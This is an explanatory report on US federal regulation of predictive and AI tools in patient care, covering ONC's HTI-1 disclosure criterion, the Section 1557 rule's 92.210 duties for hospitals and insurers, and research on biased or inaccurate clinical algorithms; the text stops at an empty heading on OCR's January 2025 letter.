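# US federal rules on AI in patient care: HTI-1 decision support transparency and Section 1557 nondiscrimination

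## Why HHS began to regulate clinical prediction tools (2010 to 2023)

Hospitals and doctors in the United States use software to predict, for example, which patients may be developing sepsis or are likely to return to hospital within a month. In 2023 and 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two rules on these tools. HTI-1, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that certifies health records software, required developers of certified software to disclose how the predictive tools they supplied work and how well they perform. The Section 1557 rule, from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), required hospitals, insurers and other recipients of federal health money to look for discrimination in the tools they use and reduce it. As of early December 2026, HTI-1's disclosure requirements are still in effect,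 but ONC has finalized their repeal in a rule called HTI-5. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter to Congress from its audit office, GAO, gives the repeal's effective date as 28 December. A federal court struck down the Section 1557 rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest "remain in force". In July 2026, however, HHS removed liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, from its main regulations on race discrimination.

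The two rules rest on separate legal powers. Congress created both before machine learning was common in hospitals.

### The certification program

ONC's power over software came from a spending program. The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law, offered doctors and hospitals extra Medicare and Medicaid payments for moving to electronic health records. A physician could collect up to $44,000 through Medicare if the software was federally certified. ONC set up its certification program in 2010 to decide which products qualified. Starting in 2015, providers that could not show that they used certified software lost part of their Medicare payments.

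Developers can sell uncertified products, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, still describes its certification program as voluntary. But a company that wants hospital customers has little practical choice about certifying. Certified software supports the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, a trade magazine's reprint of the HHS announcement of HTI-1. A requirement that ONC adds to certification therefore reaches most American patients' records without a new act of Congress.

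ONC's program works like a product standard. ONC publishes criteria for what the software must be able to do, and private bodies it has authorized test products against them. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, put the number of criteria at 60 before the repeal. The developer is responsible for meeting them. The program gives ONC no authority over how a doctor uses the product or whether a hospital turns on a given feature.

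One of those criteria dealt with clinical decision support, the alerts and reminders that appear while a clinician works in the record. It belonged to what ONC calls the Base EHR definition, the core set of functions that providers' software needs for the federal payment programs, as ONC (2023) noted in its timeline for HTI-1. Since 2012 the criterion had required software to show users a few facts about where an alert came from. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, lists them:

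- a bibliographic citation
- the developer
- the source of funding
- the release date and any revision date

Those facts suited the decision support of 2012, most of which was hand-written rules. If an alert warns that two drugs interact, a doctor can learn most of what there is to know about it from a citation to the underlying research. A predictive model, however, learns statistical relationships from past patients' records, so its reliability depends on whose records those were, what outcome the developer trained it to predict, and how it performs on patients like those now being treated. The 2012 criterion covered none of this. ONC nonetheless left it largely unchanged for a decade, while records vendors built predictive models into their products.

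The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, filled only part of the gap. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog essay on the repeal, points out that many tools inside health records still fall outside device review.

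### Section 1557 and the meaning of discrimination

OCR's power comes from civil rights law and covers the organizations that use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health program that receives federal financial assistance. Regulators call the organizations bound by it "covered entities". Nearly all hospitals are covered because they take Medicare or Medicaid money. State Medicaid agencies, many medical practices, and insurers that sell subsidized plans on the law's marketplaces are covered too. A software company that receives no federal health money generally is not. ONC could regulate the developer of a sepsis alert and OCR could regulate the hospital that acted on it, but neither office had direct authority over both.

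Congress wrote no fresh definition of discrimination for Section 1557. It pointed to four older statutes and adopted their prohibitions and their enforcement mechanisms:

| Parent statute | Ground of discrimination |
|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, color, national origin |
| Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 | Sex |
| Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Disability |
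| Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Age |

Because of this borrowing, a dispute over a parent statute carries over into health care. In 2025, for example, a court held that HHS had misread Title IX, a law about education, and struck down the gender identity provisions of the Section 1557 rule that depended on that reading.

For prediction tools, the important dispute is over what counts as racial discrimination under Title VI. Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of their race, as when a clinic turns away Black patients. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face falls harder on one group without adequate justification. The text of Title VI does not mention discriminatory effects, but federal agencies prohibited them by regulation. HHS's regulation barred recipients of its money from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory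 effect. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from an association of aging services providers, also describes prohibitions on both discriminatory purpose and discriminatory effect. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece critical of the later repeal, calls disparate impact one of the law's "two legal pillars".

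An investigator applying the disparate impact standard first uses statistics to check whether a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Proof that the organization intended to discriminate is not required. If the practice does cause disproportionate harm, the organization must show a substantial, legitimate reason for it. Even a good reason may not be enough if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

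Disparate impact rules matter a great deal for software because a statistical model has no motive, and the people who build or buy one seldom intend to harm a racial group. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes disparate impact as the usual primary framework for discrimination concerns about AI. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations under Title VI. Patients could complain to OCR, but if OCR chose not to act on a racial disparity, those regulations gave them no way to sue. Courts have disagreed on whether Section 1557 separately allows such suits.

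### What researchers found in the tools

Between 2019 and 2021, three pieces of evidence made prediction tools a regulatory concern rather than just a technical one. They concerned different kinds of failure, which helps explain why HHS issued two rules.

The best known is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. It examined a commercial tool that health systems used to pick patients for care management, a program of extra nursing help and easier appointments for people with complex illness. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool computed each patient's risk score from insurance claims without using race. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th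 percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes control and other laboratory measures.

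The cause was the developer's choice to predict the cost of a patient's care over the following year as a proxy for medical need. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in annual costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The tool predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients at the cutoff, the Black share of automatically flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

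The study used data from only one hospital, but the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. It also worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. This comes close to a textbook disparate impact case. The tool did not use race and nobody had shown intent to discriminate, but the effects were large and a less discriminatory alternative was available.

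The sepsis evidence concerns the more basic question of whether a widely used tool worked. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that scored inpatients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, but Epic had published little about its performance. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles, John Donnelly and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

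The Michigan team measured the model's overall performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%. It still triggered alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

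Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the local tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before switching the model on. This is a fair criticism of a study from a single health system, and other definitions of sepsis would change the numbers. But the objection also implies that hospitals need to know how the developer built the model and on which patients, because they can hardly tune it sensibly otherwise. The hospitals had lacked that information, and civil rights law could do little to help because the study's finding was not about race or any other protected characteristic.

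The third case involved no machine learning. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation that uses age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The two standard American equations also adjusted for race, multiplying the result for Black patients by 1.212 in the 1999 version and 1.159 in the 2009 version. Their developers had found that Black study participants had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function and, on thin evidence, attributed this to greater muscle mass.

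A higher estimate makes a patient's kidneys look healthier. Patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The 2009 equation would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to almost 21, so the patient would not yet qualify. Salman Ahmed and colleagues (2021) recalculated the estimates without the multiplier for 2,225 Black patients in a Boston-area kidney disease registry. A third of the patients moved to a more severe stage of disease, and 64 newly met the transplant threshold.

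Dropping the race term had a drawback, since a lower estimate can also lead doctors to reduce the dose of a useful drug or withhold it. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) refitted the equation without race and found that the new version underestimated kidney function by a median of 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology judged these errors acceptable and recommended the new equation in September 2021. In 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for the waiting list.

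Unlike the care management tool, the kidney equations used race openly as an input, so a regulator could challenge them as different treatment by race without having to argue that their effects were unequal. The race multiplier was also in the published formula, where anyone could find it. The cost proxy and the sepsis model's weak performance became known only because researchers obtained the data and ran their own tests.

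### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

OCR acted first, with a new Section 1557 rule that HHS proposed on 4 August 2022. It was the third since the law passed, after versions in 2016 and 2020. Most of it concerned other matters, such as language assistance and the scope of sex discrimination, but one short provision barred covered entities from discriminating through "the use of clinical algorithms in its decision-making". In the accompanying discussion, HHS used the kidney equations as an example. It also explained that hospitals that buy their software would not be liable for an algorithm someone else had developed, but could be liable for decisions they made in reliance on it. The proposal did not explain how a hospital could discover a problem like the cost proxy without seeing inside the product.

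In April 2023, ONC proposed replacing the 2012 decision support criterion with one for "decision support interventions", a term that expressly included predictive models. The proposal would give users much more information about how developers had built and tested these models. Developers would also have to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so. The draft applied to certified software that "enables or interfaces with" a predictive tool, wording broad enough to affect models built by other companies or by hospitals.

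On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required HHS to set up an AI Task Force and produce a strategic plan for AI in health care. The plan had to address, among other things, safety, bias and the monitoring of tools in use. On 13 December, HHS (2023) announced the final HTI-1 rule, calling its transparency requirements the "first of its kind".

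## What HTI-1 required of software developers (December 2023 to January 2025)

The final rule put ONC's decision support requirements into one certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which replaced the clinical decision support criterion that ONC had last updated in 2015. ONC wanted to give users enough information to judge whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES).

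The criterion has six parts, which ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces from the regulation. The first three cover basic functions. Decision support must appear while a person is using the software, and hospitals must be able to configure it for different roles and choose which tools to switch on. The other three contain most of the new requirements, which cover the information the software holds about each tool, access to that information, and how the developer manages risk.

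### Which tools counted as predictive

Under the final definition, a predictive decision support intervention, or predictive DSI, is technology that meets three conditions:

- It "supports decision-making".
- It uses "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data".
- Its output is a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

The second condition does most of the sorting. A tool is predictive if its developer fitted it to data, and not if people wrote its rules in advance. Complexity makes no difference, so a simple equation can qualify alongside a neural network. ONC gave examples of how it would probably classify common tools, though it cautioned that each case depends on its facts:

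| Tool | Predictive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert trained on patient records | Yes | It learned which measurements precede sepsis |
| LACE+, a score for the risk of death or readmission after discharge | Yes | Researchers derived it from patient data |
| Estimated kidney function | Yes | Researchers fitted the equation to patient data |
| Language model that drafts clinical notes | Yes | It learned from a large body of text and helps decide what to document |
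| Reminder that follows a fixed clinical guideline | No | People wrote the rule in advance |
| SOFA, a score for organ failure | No | Experts agreed on how to assign the points |
| Body mass index | No | It is weight divided by height squared |
| Child growth chart | No | It shows the spread of one measurement, not a relationship between several |

A generative model that drafts treatment recommendations would also qualify, since a recommendation is one of the listed outputs. ONC included language models over the objections of some commenters, who thought them too different from other predictive tools. Language models typically learn by predicting the next word in a text, so a developer can measure how often their predictions match the actual text. The definition excluded models that only group similar records without any known outcome, because there is no right answer to check their accuracy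 or fairness against.

Guideline reminders and scores like SOFA fell into a second category, evidence-based decision support, if the software actively presented them to users during care. The software had to hold 13 facts about each tool. The old criterion already required four of them. The other nine concerned whether the tool used a patient's race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health status assessments. The software also had to let users give feedback on evidence-based alerts and let the hospital export that feedback with a record of what the user did, such as accepting or overriding the alert.

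### The 31 source attributes

The list was much longer for predictive tools. The software had to have fields for 31 facts, known in the rule as source attributes, in nine categories. Some fields described what the tool produces and whom it is for. Others covered the training data, including which of the nine demographic and social items the tool uses as inputs and how well the data represents different groups. Two described how the developer tried to make the tool fair. Several more were for test results, with separate entries for validity (how well the tool predicts) and fairness.

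A model usually does best on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so the rule also created separate fields for test results from those hospitals, from elsewhere ("external validation") and from the user's own hospital.

Developers could mark 11 of the 31 fields as unavailable. These covered external validation, local results, effects on patients' outcomes, and the schedule for updates. The other 20 had to be complete and current. However, ONC (2024) told developers in its resource guide that if a model came from published research and they could not access its training data, they could say that the information was unavailable and impossible to re-create.

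The table below shows what a complete record for a sepsis alert might look like. The tool, its developer and all the figures are invented. A dagger (†) marks the fields that a developer could leave unavailable.

| Category | Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer and contact | Fictional records vendor; support desk |
| | Funding source | Vendor's own funds |
| | Value produced | Score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis within six hours |
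| | Type of output | Prediction |
| Purpose | Intended use | Prompt staff to assess a patient for sepsis |
| | Intended patients | Adults on general wards |
| | Intended users | Ward nurses and doctors |
| | Role in decisions | Informs clinical judgment |
| Cautions | Situations or groups to avoid | Children, maternity patients, intensive care |
| | Known risks and limits | Scores lag when staff enter vital signs late |
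| Development | Who was in the training data | Adult inpatients at three hospitals, 2018 to 2021, except stays under 12 hours |
| | Demographic and social inputs | Date of birth and sex |
| | Representativeness of the data | 52% female, 22% Black, 9% Hispanic; median age 61 |
| | Relevance to the intended setting | All three were urban teaching hospitals; rural patients may differ |
| Fairness process | Approach to fairness | Vendor compared missed cases by race, sex and age |
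| | Steps to reduce bias | Vendor dropped an input that lowered scores for patients with few past visits |
| External validation | Data source and setting† | Not available |
| | Who did the testing† | Not available |
| | Representativeness of the data† | Not available |
| | Testing process† | Not available |
| Performance | Validity, same source as training data | Area under the curve 0.81 |
| | Fairness, same source as training data | Finds 70% of sepsis cases in white patients, 66% in Black patients |
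| | Validity, external data† | Not available |
| | Fairness, external data† | Not available |
| | Studies of patient outcomes† | Not available |
| Maintenance | How the vendor monitors validity | Review every six months |
| | Validity, local data† | Area under the curve 0.72, entered by the hospital |
| | How the vendor monitors fairness | Same review, by race, sex and age |
| | Fairness, local data† | Not available |
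| Updates | Process and frequency† | Vendor retrains the model once a year |
| | How often the vendor corrects problems† | At each six-month review |

A hospital would learn from this record that the model comes from urban teaching hospitals, that nobody has reported testing it elsewhere, and that it performs noticeably worse on the hospital's own patients. But the record would meet the rule even with eight entries marked "Not available", including all those on external validation.

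According to ONC, if a customer tested a tool for fairness after installation and the developer knew the results, the developer had to add them to the entries it had left blank. The rule did not require anyone to run such a test.

Another weakness of the fairness fields was that the rule did not specify how to measure fairness. For example, if a records developer had supplied the care management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the field for the value produced would have shown that the tool predicted cost, which might have alerted a careful buyer. But the developer could have measured fairness by comparing how accurately the tool predicted cost for Black and white patients, and the tool looked fair on that measure.

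### Tools from other companies and who could see the records

Developers had to provide this information only for tools they "supplied" as part of their certified software. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) defines these as tools that a developer has "authored, developed, or explicitly offered" to its customers, so a developer can be responsible for a model it did not build. If a records vendor includes another company's stroke model in its certified product and offers it to hospitals, the vendor must provide the information. If a hospital buys the same model directly from the company that made it, HTI-1 does not require anyone to provide the information, even if the model draws its data from the vendor's software and displays its score there.

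For tools like these, the vendor had to provide only the empty fields and a way to fill them in. A hospital that built its own model could document it in the same format, and one that bought a model could ask the seller for the information. The software also had to let hospitals change existing entries and add their own fields. For example, a hospital that retested a sepsis alert after three months could replace the old local result. The vendor was not responsible for the accuracy of its customers' entries.

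The records were not public. The rule gave access to "a limited set of identified users", and the hospital could choose a few administrators or include doctors and nurses. The descriptions had to be in plain language, but ONC confirmed that the rule did not require any user to read them.

### Intervention risk management

The criterion's last part required developers to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, which the rule calls intervention risk management. It had three elements:

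- **Risk analysis.** The developer had to examine possible harms relating to eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.
- **Risk mitigation.** The developer had to take steps to reduce the risks it found.
- **Governance.** The developer had to set and apply internal policies, including policies on how it acquired, managed and used data.

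For a sepsis alert, the analysis might estimate how often the tool would miss a case and which patients those misses would harm most. Mitigation might include a procedure for switching the alert off if its performance declined. ONC suggested such measures but did not require them. It pointed developers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework and allowed them to treat some tools more rigorously than others.

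Developers had to make a summary of these practices public, though not the source attributes. They gave the private body that certified their software a web link to the summary, which anyone had to be able to open without registering or taking any other step. The certification body reviewed the summary before issuing a certificate and posted it on ONC's public list of certified products. Developers chose how much detail to include, so a patient or researcher could learn little about a particular tool from a summary that met the requirement.

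### No minimum standard and no approval

HTI-1 was a disclosure rule. It set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, and certification did not mean that ONC had approved a model. ONC considered minimums premature because researchers and industry groups were still developing ways to evaluate these tools and had not agreed on a method. This was reasonable in 2023, but it meant a developer could disclose poor results and keep its certificate.

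Checks on the disclosures were also light. Developers attested to their certification body that they met the criterion, and as of May 2024 ONC had no test procedure for it. They did have to submit plans and results for "real world testing", which tested whether customers could use both kinds of decision support in practice, but not whether a model's predictions were right.

The rule did not apply to software outside the certification program. In *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC health IT certification program* (2023), the law firm DLA Piper notes this limit but still expects the rule to affect a broad patient population.

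### Objections and changes from the proposal

Most commenters supported the goal of transparency, but many thought ONC's April 2023 proposal was too broad. Its duties extended to tools made by others, and developers would have had to attest whether their products enabled or connected to any predictive tools. Some commenters argued that ONC had no authority over uncertified software that merely connected to a certified product. In the final rule's most important change, ONC dropped the attestation and limited the duties to tools that developers supplied. This made the rule easier to defend and comply with, but removed any duty to document many of the tools that hospitals build or buy elsewhere.

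Other commenters questioned whether ONC had any authority to regulate predictive tools. ONC replied that Congress had included clinical decision support in the HITECH Act's definition of a qualified electronic health record without setting specific limits, and that Congress had expected certification criteria to change with technology. ONC also cited the purposes Congress had given it, which include reducing medical errors and health disparities.

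Objections about burden focused on the definition. Commenters asked ONC to cover only clinical tools, or only high-risk ones, and to leave out software for tasks such as billing. ONC refused. It argued that risk levels are hard to define and that administrative tools can also affect care, citing research on racial bias in appointment scheduling. It made only small changes to the definition's wording. Elsewhere it gave more ground:

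- Developers no longer had to produce the detailed risk management documentation in the proposal.
- The feedback function applied only to evidence-based tools, after commenters warned that recording users' actions would make software harder to use.
- ONC removed an old requirement to support "infobuttons", links from a patient's record to reference material, which few customers used.

Developers also worried about trade secrets. In response, ONC confirmed that the public risk summary need not reveal a model's code, its tuning and parameter settings, or how the developer selected its variables. ONC understood these details to be the main source of developers' concerns about intellectual property. ONC's answer was fairly strong because a hospital can judge a tool's performance without seeing its code.

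Some commenters wanted ONC to exempt tools that the FDA had already authorized as medical devices, as well as decision support that Congress had excluded from FDA review. ONC declined both requests. It argued that the two agencies had different powers and purposes, and that it had worked with the FDA to align their requirements. A manufacturer with an authorized device would already have much of the information that HTI-1 required, and users would benefit from having it at the point of care. This reduced duplicate work but did not eliminate it, because the manufacturer or the records developer would still have to put the information into ONC's format and keep it current. The narrower scope probably helped device makers more, because those selling directly to hospitals no longer had a role under the rule.

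Some commenters wanted ONC to strengthen the proposal by holding developers accountable and requiring tests across patient populations. ONC did not add a testing requirement. It pointed to the fairness fields and noted that some users had separate duties under civil rights law.

### The dates

ONC published the rule on 9 January 2024 and mistakenly gave it an effective date of 8 February. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule cannot take effect until 60 days after its publication or its receipt by Congress, whichever is later. Congress received this rule on 10 January, so a correction in the Federal Register (2024) moved the effective date to 11 March 2024.

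The more important deadline for developers was 31 December 2024. By then they had to update their products to the new criterion, deliver the updates to customers and submit links to their risk summaries. Developers had asked for more time, but Fox reported in *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*, a Healthcare IT News article, that ONC had postponed only some of the rule's other deadlines. ONC reasoned that the technology was changing quickly and that much of the new criterion built on functions developers already had.

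On 1 January 2025 the old criterion expired, and only the new one counted toward the Base EHR definition. From that day, developers also had to keep reviewing their source attributes, risk management practices and public summaries, and update them as necessary. A developer that offered no predictive tools could still certify its software. It did not have to carry out risk management or provide information about particular models, but its software still had to include the 31 fields for tools that customers obtained elsewhere.

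## What the Section 1557 rule required of hospitals and insurers (May 2024 to 2025)

HTI-1 gave hospitals information about predictive tools but did not make anyone act on it. OCR's final Section 1557 rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 6 May 2024, put duties on the hospitals and insurers that use the tools. The relevant provision, 45 CFR 92.210, has three short paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) bans covered entities from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools".
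- Paragraph (b) gives them an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure any of those six characteristics.
- Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The ban took effect on 5 July 2024. OCR allowed 300 more days for paragraphs (b) and (c), which therefore applied from 1 May 2025. For almost ten months, a hospital could violate the ban by using a tool that it had no specific duty to look for. Some summaries wrongly put the later date in 2026. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, wrongly gives 1 May 2025 as the start of the ban itself.

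The rule also covered more doctors. HHS changed its position on Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services, and now counts those payments as federal financial assistance. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), any provider or supplier that receives Medicare payments is now a covered entity.

### What counts as a tool

The rule's definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making. This includes paper flowcharts as well as AI models, whether the models advise a doctor or act on their own. OCR's main example of a paper tool was crisis standards of care, the guidelines states used during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide who should get scarce treatment. A triage flowchart can be discriminatory if it screens out disabled patients without an individual assessment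 or without allowing for the extra time some need to respond to treatment.

The rule also covers insurers' tools that affect the care patients receive, such as software used to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization) or whether a treatment is medically necessary. OCR cited press reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, had used such a tool to deny rehabilitation claims without considering patients' individual circumstances.

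Tools for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, appointment scheduling, staffing and supplies fall outside 92.210 when their use is unrelated to clinical decisions about patients. HTI-1 did cover administrative tools, so neither rule's scope fits neatly inside the other's:

| Tool | Predictive under HTI-1? | Covered by 92.210? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert trained on patient records | Yes | Yes |
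| Paper flowchart for triage | No | Yes |
| Insurer's software for judging medical necessity | Only if it learned from data | Yes |
| Model that predicts missed appointments | Yes | Not if used only for scheduling |

OCR asked the public whether it should later extend 92.210 to administrative tools. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still covered all of a hospital's operations. A discriminatory scheduling model could therefore be unlawful, but 92.210 did not require the hospital to check the model for discrimination.

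### What "reasonable efforts" meant

Many clinical tools use age or sex, so a hospital's list under paragraph (b) could be long. OCR did not expect hospitals to treat every input alike. It called race "highly suspect" but thought age was more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. For a tool that uses age, a hospital might satisfy paragraph (c) just by showing that medical evidence supports using age.

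If a hospital had reason to believe that a tool used a protected characteristic, or should have known that it could discriminate, OCR expected the hospital to check public sources or ask the developer. Hospitals did not have to obtain training data or other details from developers for every product they bought. OCR had listed suspect race-based tools in its 2022 proposal, in fields including heart surgery, obstetrics, cancer and lung medicine. It also pointed hospitals to medical journals, professional associations, news reports and an online database by Shyam Visweswaran and colleagues, who had found 39 race-based risk calculators and 15 medications with race-based recommendations.

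OCR said that it would judge each hospital's efforts to identify tools on the facts. The factors it might consider included:

- the organization's size and resources, so that a large hospital with an IT department would have to do more than a small practice
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended, or had customized it
- whether the developer had provided information about possible discrimination, or the organization had found a protected characteristic among the inputs
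- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools, such as questioning developers or reviewing complaints

The duty to reduce risk was just as flexible. Commenters asked OCR to require steps such as staff training, written policies and annual reports to OCR. OCR agreed that many of these were good practice but required none of them. It reasoned that hospitals cannot always eliminate bias and that the tools also serve important purposes. A hospital could therefore keep an imperfect tool if it took reasonable steps to limit the harm, but it could not be certain it had done enough.

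### The kidney equation and the cost-based tool

The older kidney function equations, which included a race multiplier, show the three paragraphs working as OCR intended. OCR considered the multiplier discriminatory, so a hospital that used these equations risked violating the ban in paragraph (a). Paragraph (b) required the hospital to identify them, which was easy because race was an explicit input and OCR had named them as an example.

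Under paragraph (c), the obvious remedy was to switch to the 2021 equation, which leaves out race. OCR did not forbid the older versions outright, but HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to covered entities, required hospitals that kept the multiplier to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black did not lose referrals or places on transplant lists that they would have received if recorded as non-Black. In practice, staff would need to compare results with and without the multiplier, which leaves little reason to keep it. The 2021 equation still uses age and sex, so it also belongs on the hospital's list, but the evidence behind those inputs should be enough to justify them.

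The care management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied fits the rule less well. It did not use race as an input, and it caused harm by using cost as a proxy for medical need. OCR said that Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by proxy, that is, through a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic. But because so many variables can do this, OCR did not require hospitals to search for them and advised only that they "exercise caution" with tools known to use indirect measures. Using a tool whose only connection to race is a proxy can therefore violate paragraph (a) without triggering the duties in (b) and (c). This is a serious gap, since DLA Piper attributes much of the bias in health care AI to implicit bias, which the rule did not directly address.

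A complaint about the cost-based tool under paragraph (a) would have relied mainly on disparate impact. Such a case became much harder to bring in 2026, when HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The gap may be narrower than it appears. The cost-based tool used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it on those grounds. Paragraph (c) then requires efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using the tool. Its wording does not limit those efforts to the characteristics the tool measures, so read literally, it would cover racial bias. However, OCR did not state this reading explicitly, and its advice on age and race mostly concerned the input that had caused the tool to be identified.

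OCR took a similarly broad approach to pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen. They can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which can delay treatment. Although they do not take race as an input, OCR named them in its letter as a tool whose risks hospitals may have to reduce, for example by training staff to check for other signs of breathing trouble. OCR seems to have expected hospitals to address well-known problems whether or not paragraph (b) strictly applied.

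### How the two rules were meant to fit together

OCR worked with ONC while both offices were writing their rules, and it expected HTI-1's disclosures to "work in tandem" with 92.210. For example, a hospital administrator drawing up the list of tools for May 2025 could open the source attributes for a sepsis alert that came with the hospital's records software and check the field for demographic and social inputs. If the entry was "date of birth and sex", the tool belonged on the list. The fields on fairness and known risks could then help the hospital decide what to do about the tool. Developers had to supply this information by the end of 2024, four months before the hospital's duties began.

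The disclosures also made it harder for a hospital to argue that it did not know a tool might discriminate. OCR could consider whether the developer had given the hospital information about possible discrimination, and a hospital with that information in its own software would struggle to explain why it had done nothing.

But 92.210 applied equally to tools for which HTI-1 required no disclosure, such as models that a hospital bought directly from another company. The HTI-1 fields also did not exactly match the six protected characteristics. For instance, there was a field for language but none specifically for national origin.

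### Changes from the 2022 proposal and the main objections

OCR's 2022 proposal contained only the ban, which applied to "clinical algorithms". In the final rule, OCR kept the ban as paragraph (a), replaced "clinical algorithms" with a term it considered more precise, and added paragraphs (b) and (c). OCR received 85,280 comments on the whole proposed rule, more than 70,000 of them form letters, according to the copy of the rule attached to Sidley Austin's court filing in *Pritchard v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois* (2024).

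Some opponents argued that existing law already prohibited discrimination through algorithms, or that OCR should first work with the FDA and developers on a risk-based framework. OCR replied that hospitals needed more detail on how the longstanding ban applied to these tools. That reply is persuasive for paragraphs (b) and (c), which contain duties the general ban does not spell out.

Commenters also objected that hospitals and doctors do not design most of their tools and often cannot tell how they work. They thought it infeasible to audit every algorithm and feared that the extra work would worsen burnout. One wanted doctors to be liable only when a reasonable physician knew or should have known that an algorithm was likely to discriminate. The rule partly addressed this by requiring only reasonable efforts to identify tools and reduce risk, but OCR did not write a similar limit into the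 ban on discrimination. OCR also conceded that developers may not ordinarily share details of their training data and inputs with customers, so its answer to the objection depended partly on HTI-1's transparency requirements.

Other commenters wanted developers to share the liability or bear it alone, or asked for a safe harbor for anyone who used a tool as its developer intended. OCR declined these requests and held each covered entity responsible for its own use of a tool. Developers had duties under the rule only if Section 1557 applied to them. Proper use of a tool could help show that a hospital's efforts were reasonable, but it did not guarantee protection.

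OCR gave little ground to requests for special treatment:

- To commenters who said that clinicians trust FDA review, it replied that bias can still arise once a hospital puts an approved device into use.
- Small practices had to comply, although OCR would take their size into account.
- Tools designed to reduce health disparities remained subject to the ban, but hospitals could use them as long as they did not discriminate in doing so.

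Many commenters asked OCR to make hospitals tell patients which tools they used and what data had gone into them, since patients otherwise would not know whether anyone had violated 92.210. OCR refused because hospitals change tools often and notices cost money. It pointed instead to HTI-1's disclosures and to patients' right to see their own medical records. Neither was an adequate substitute, because HTI-1 gave the source attributes to users the hospital chose, not to patients, and a medical record would reveal a tool only if staff had documented its use.

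### OCR's letter of January 2025

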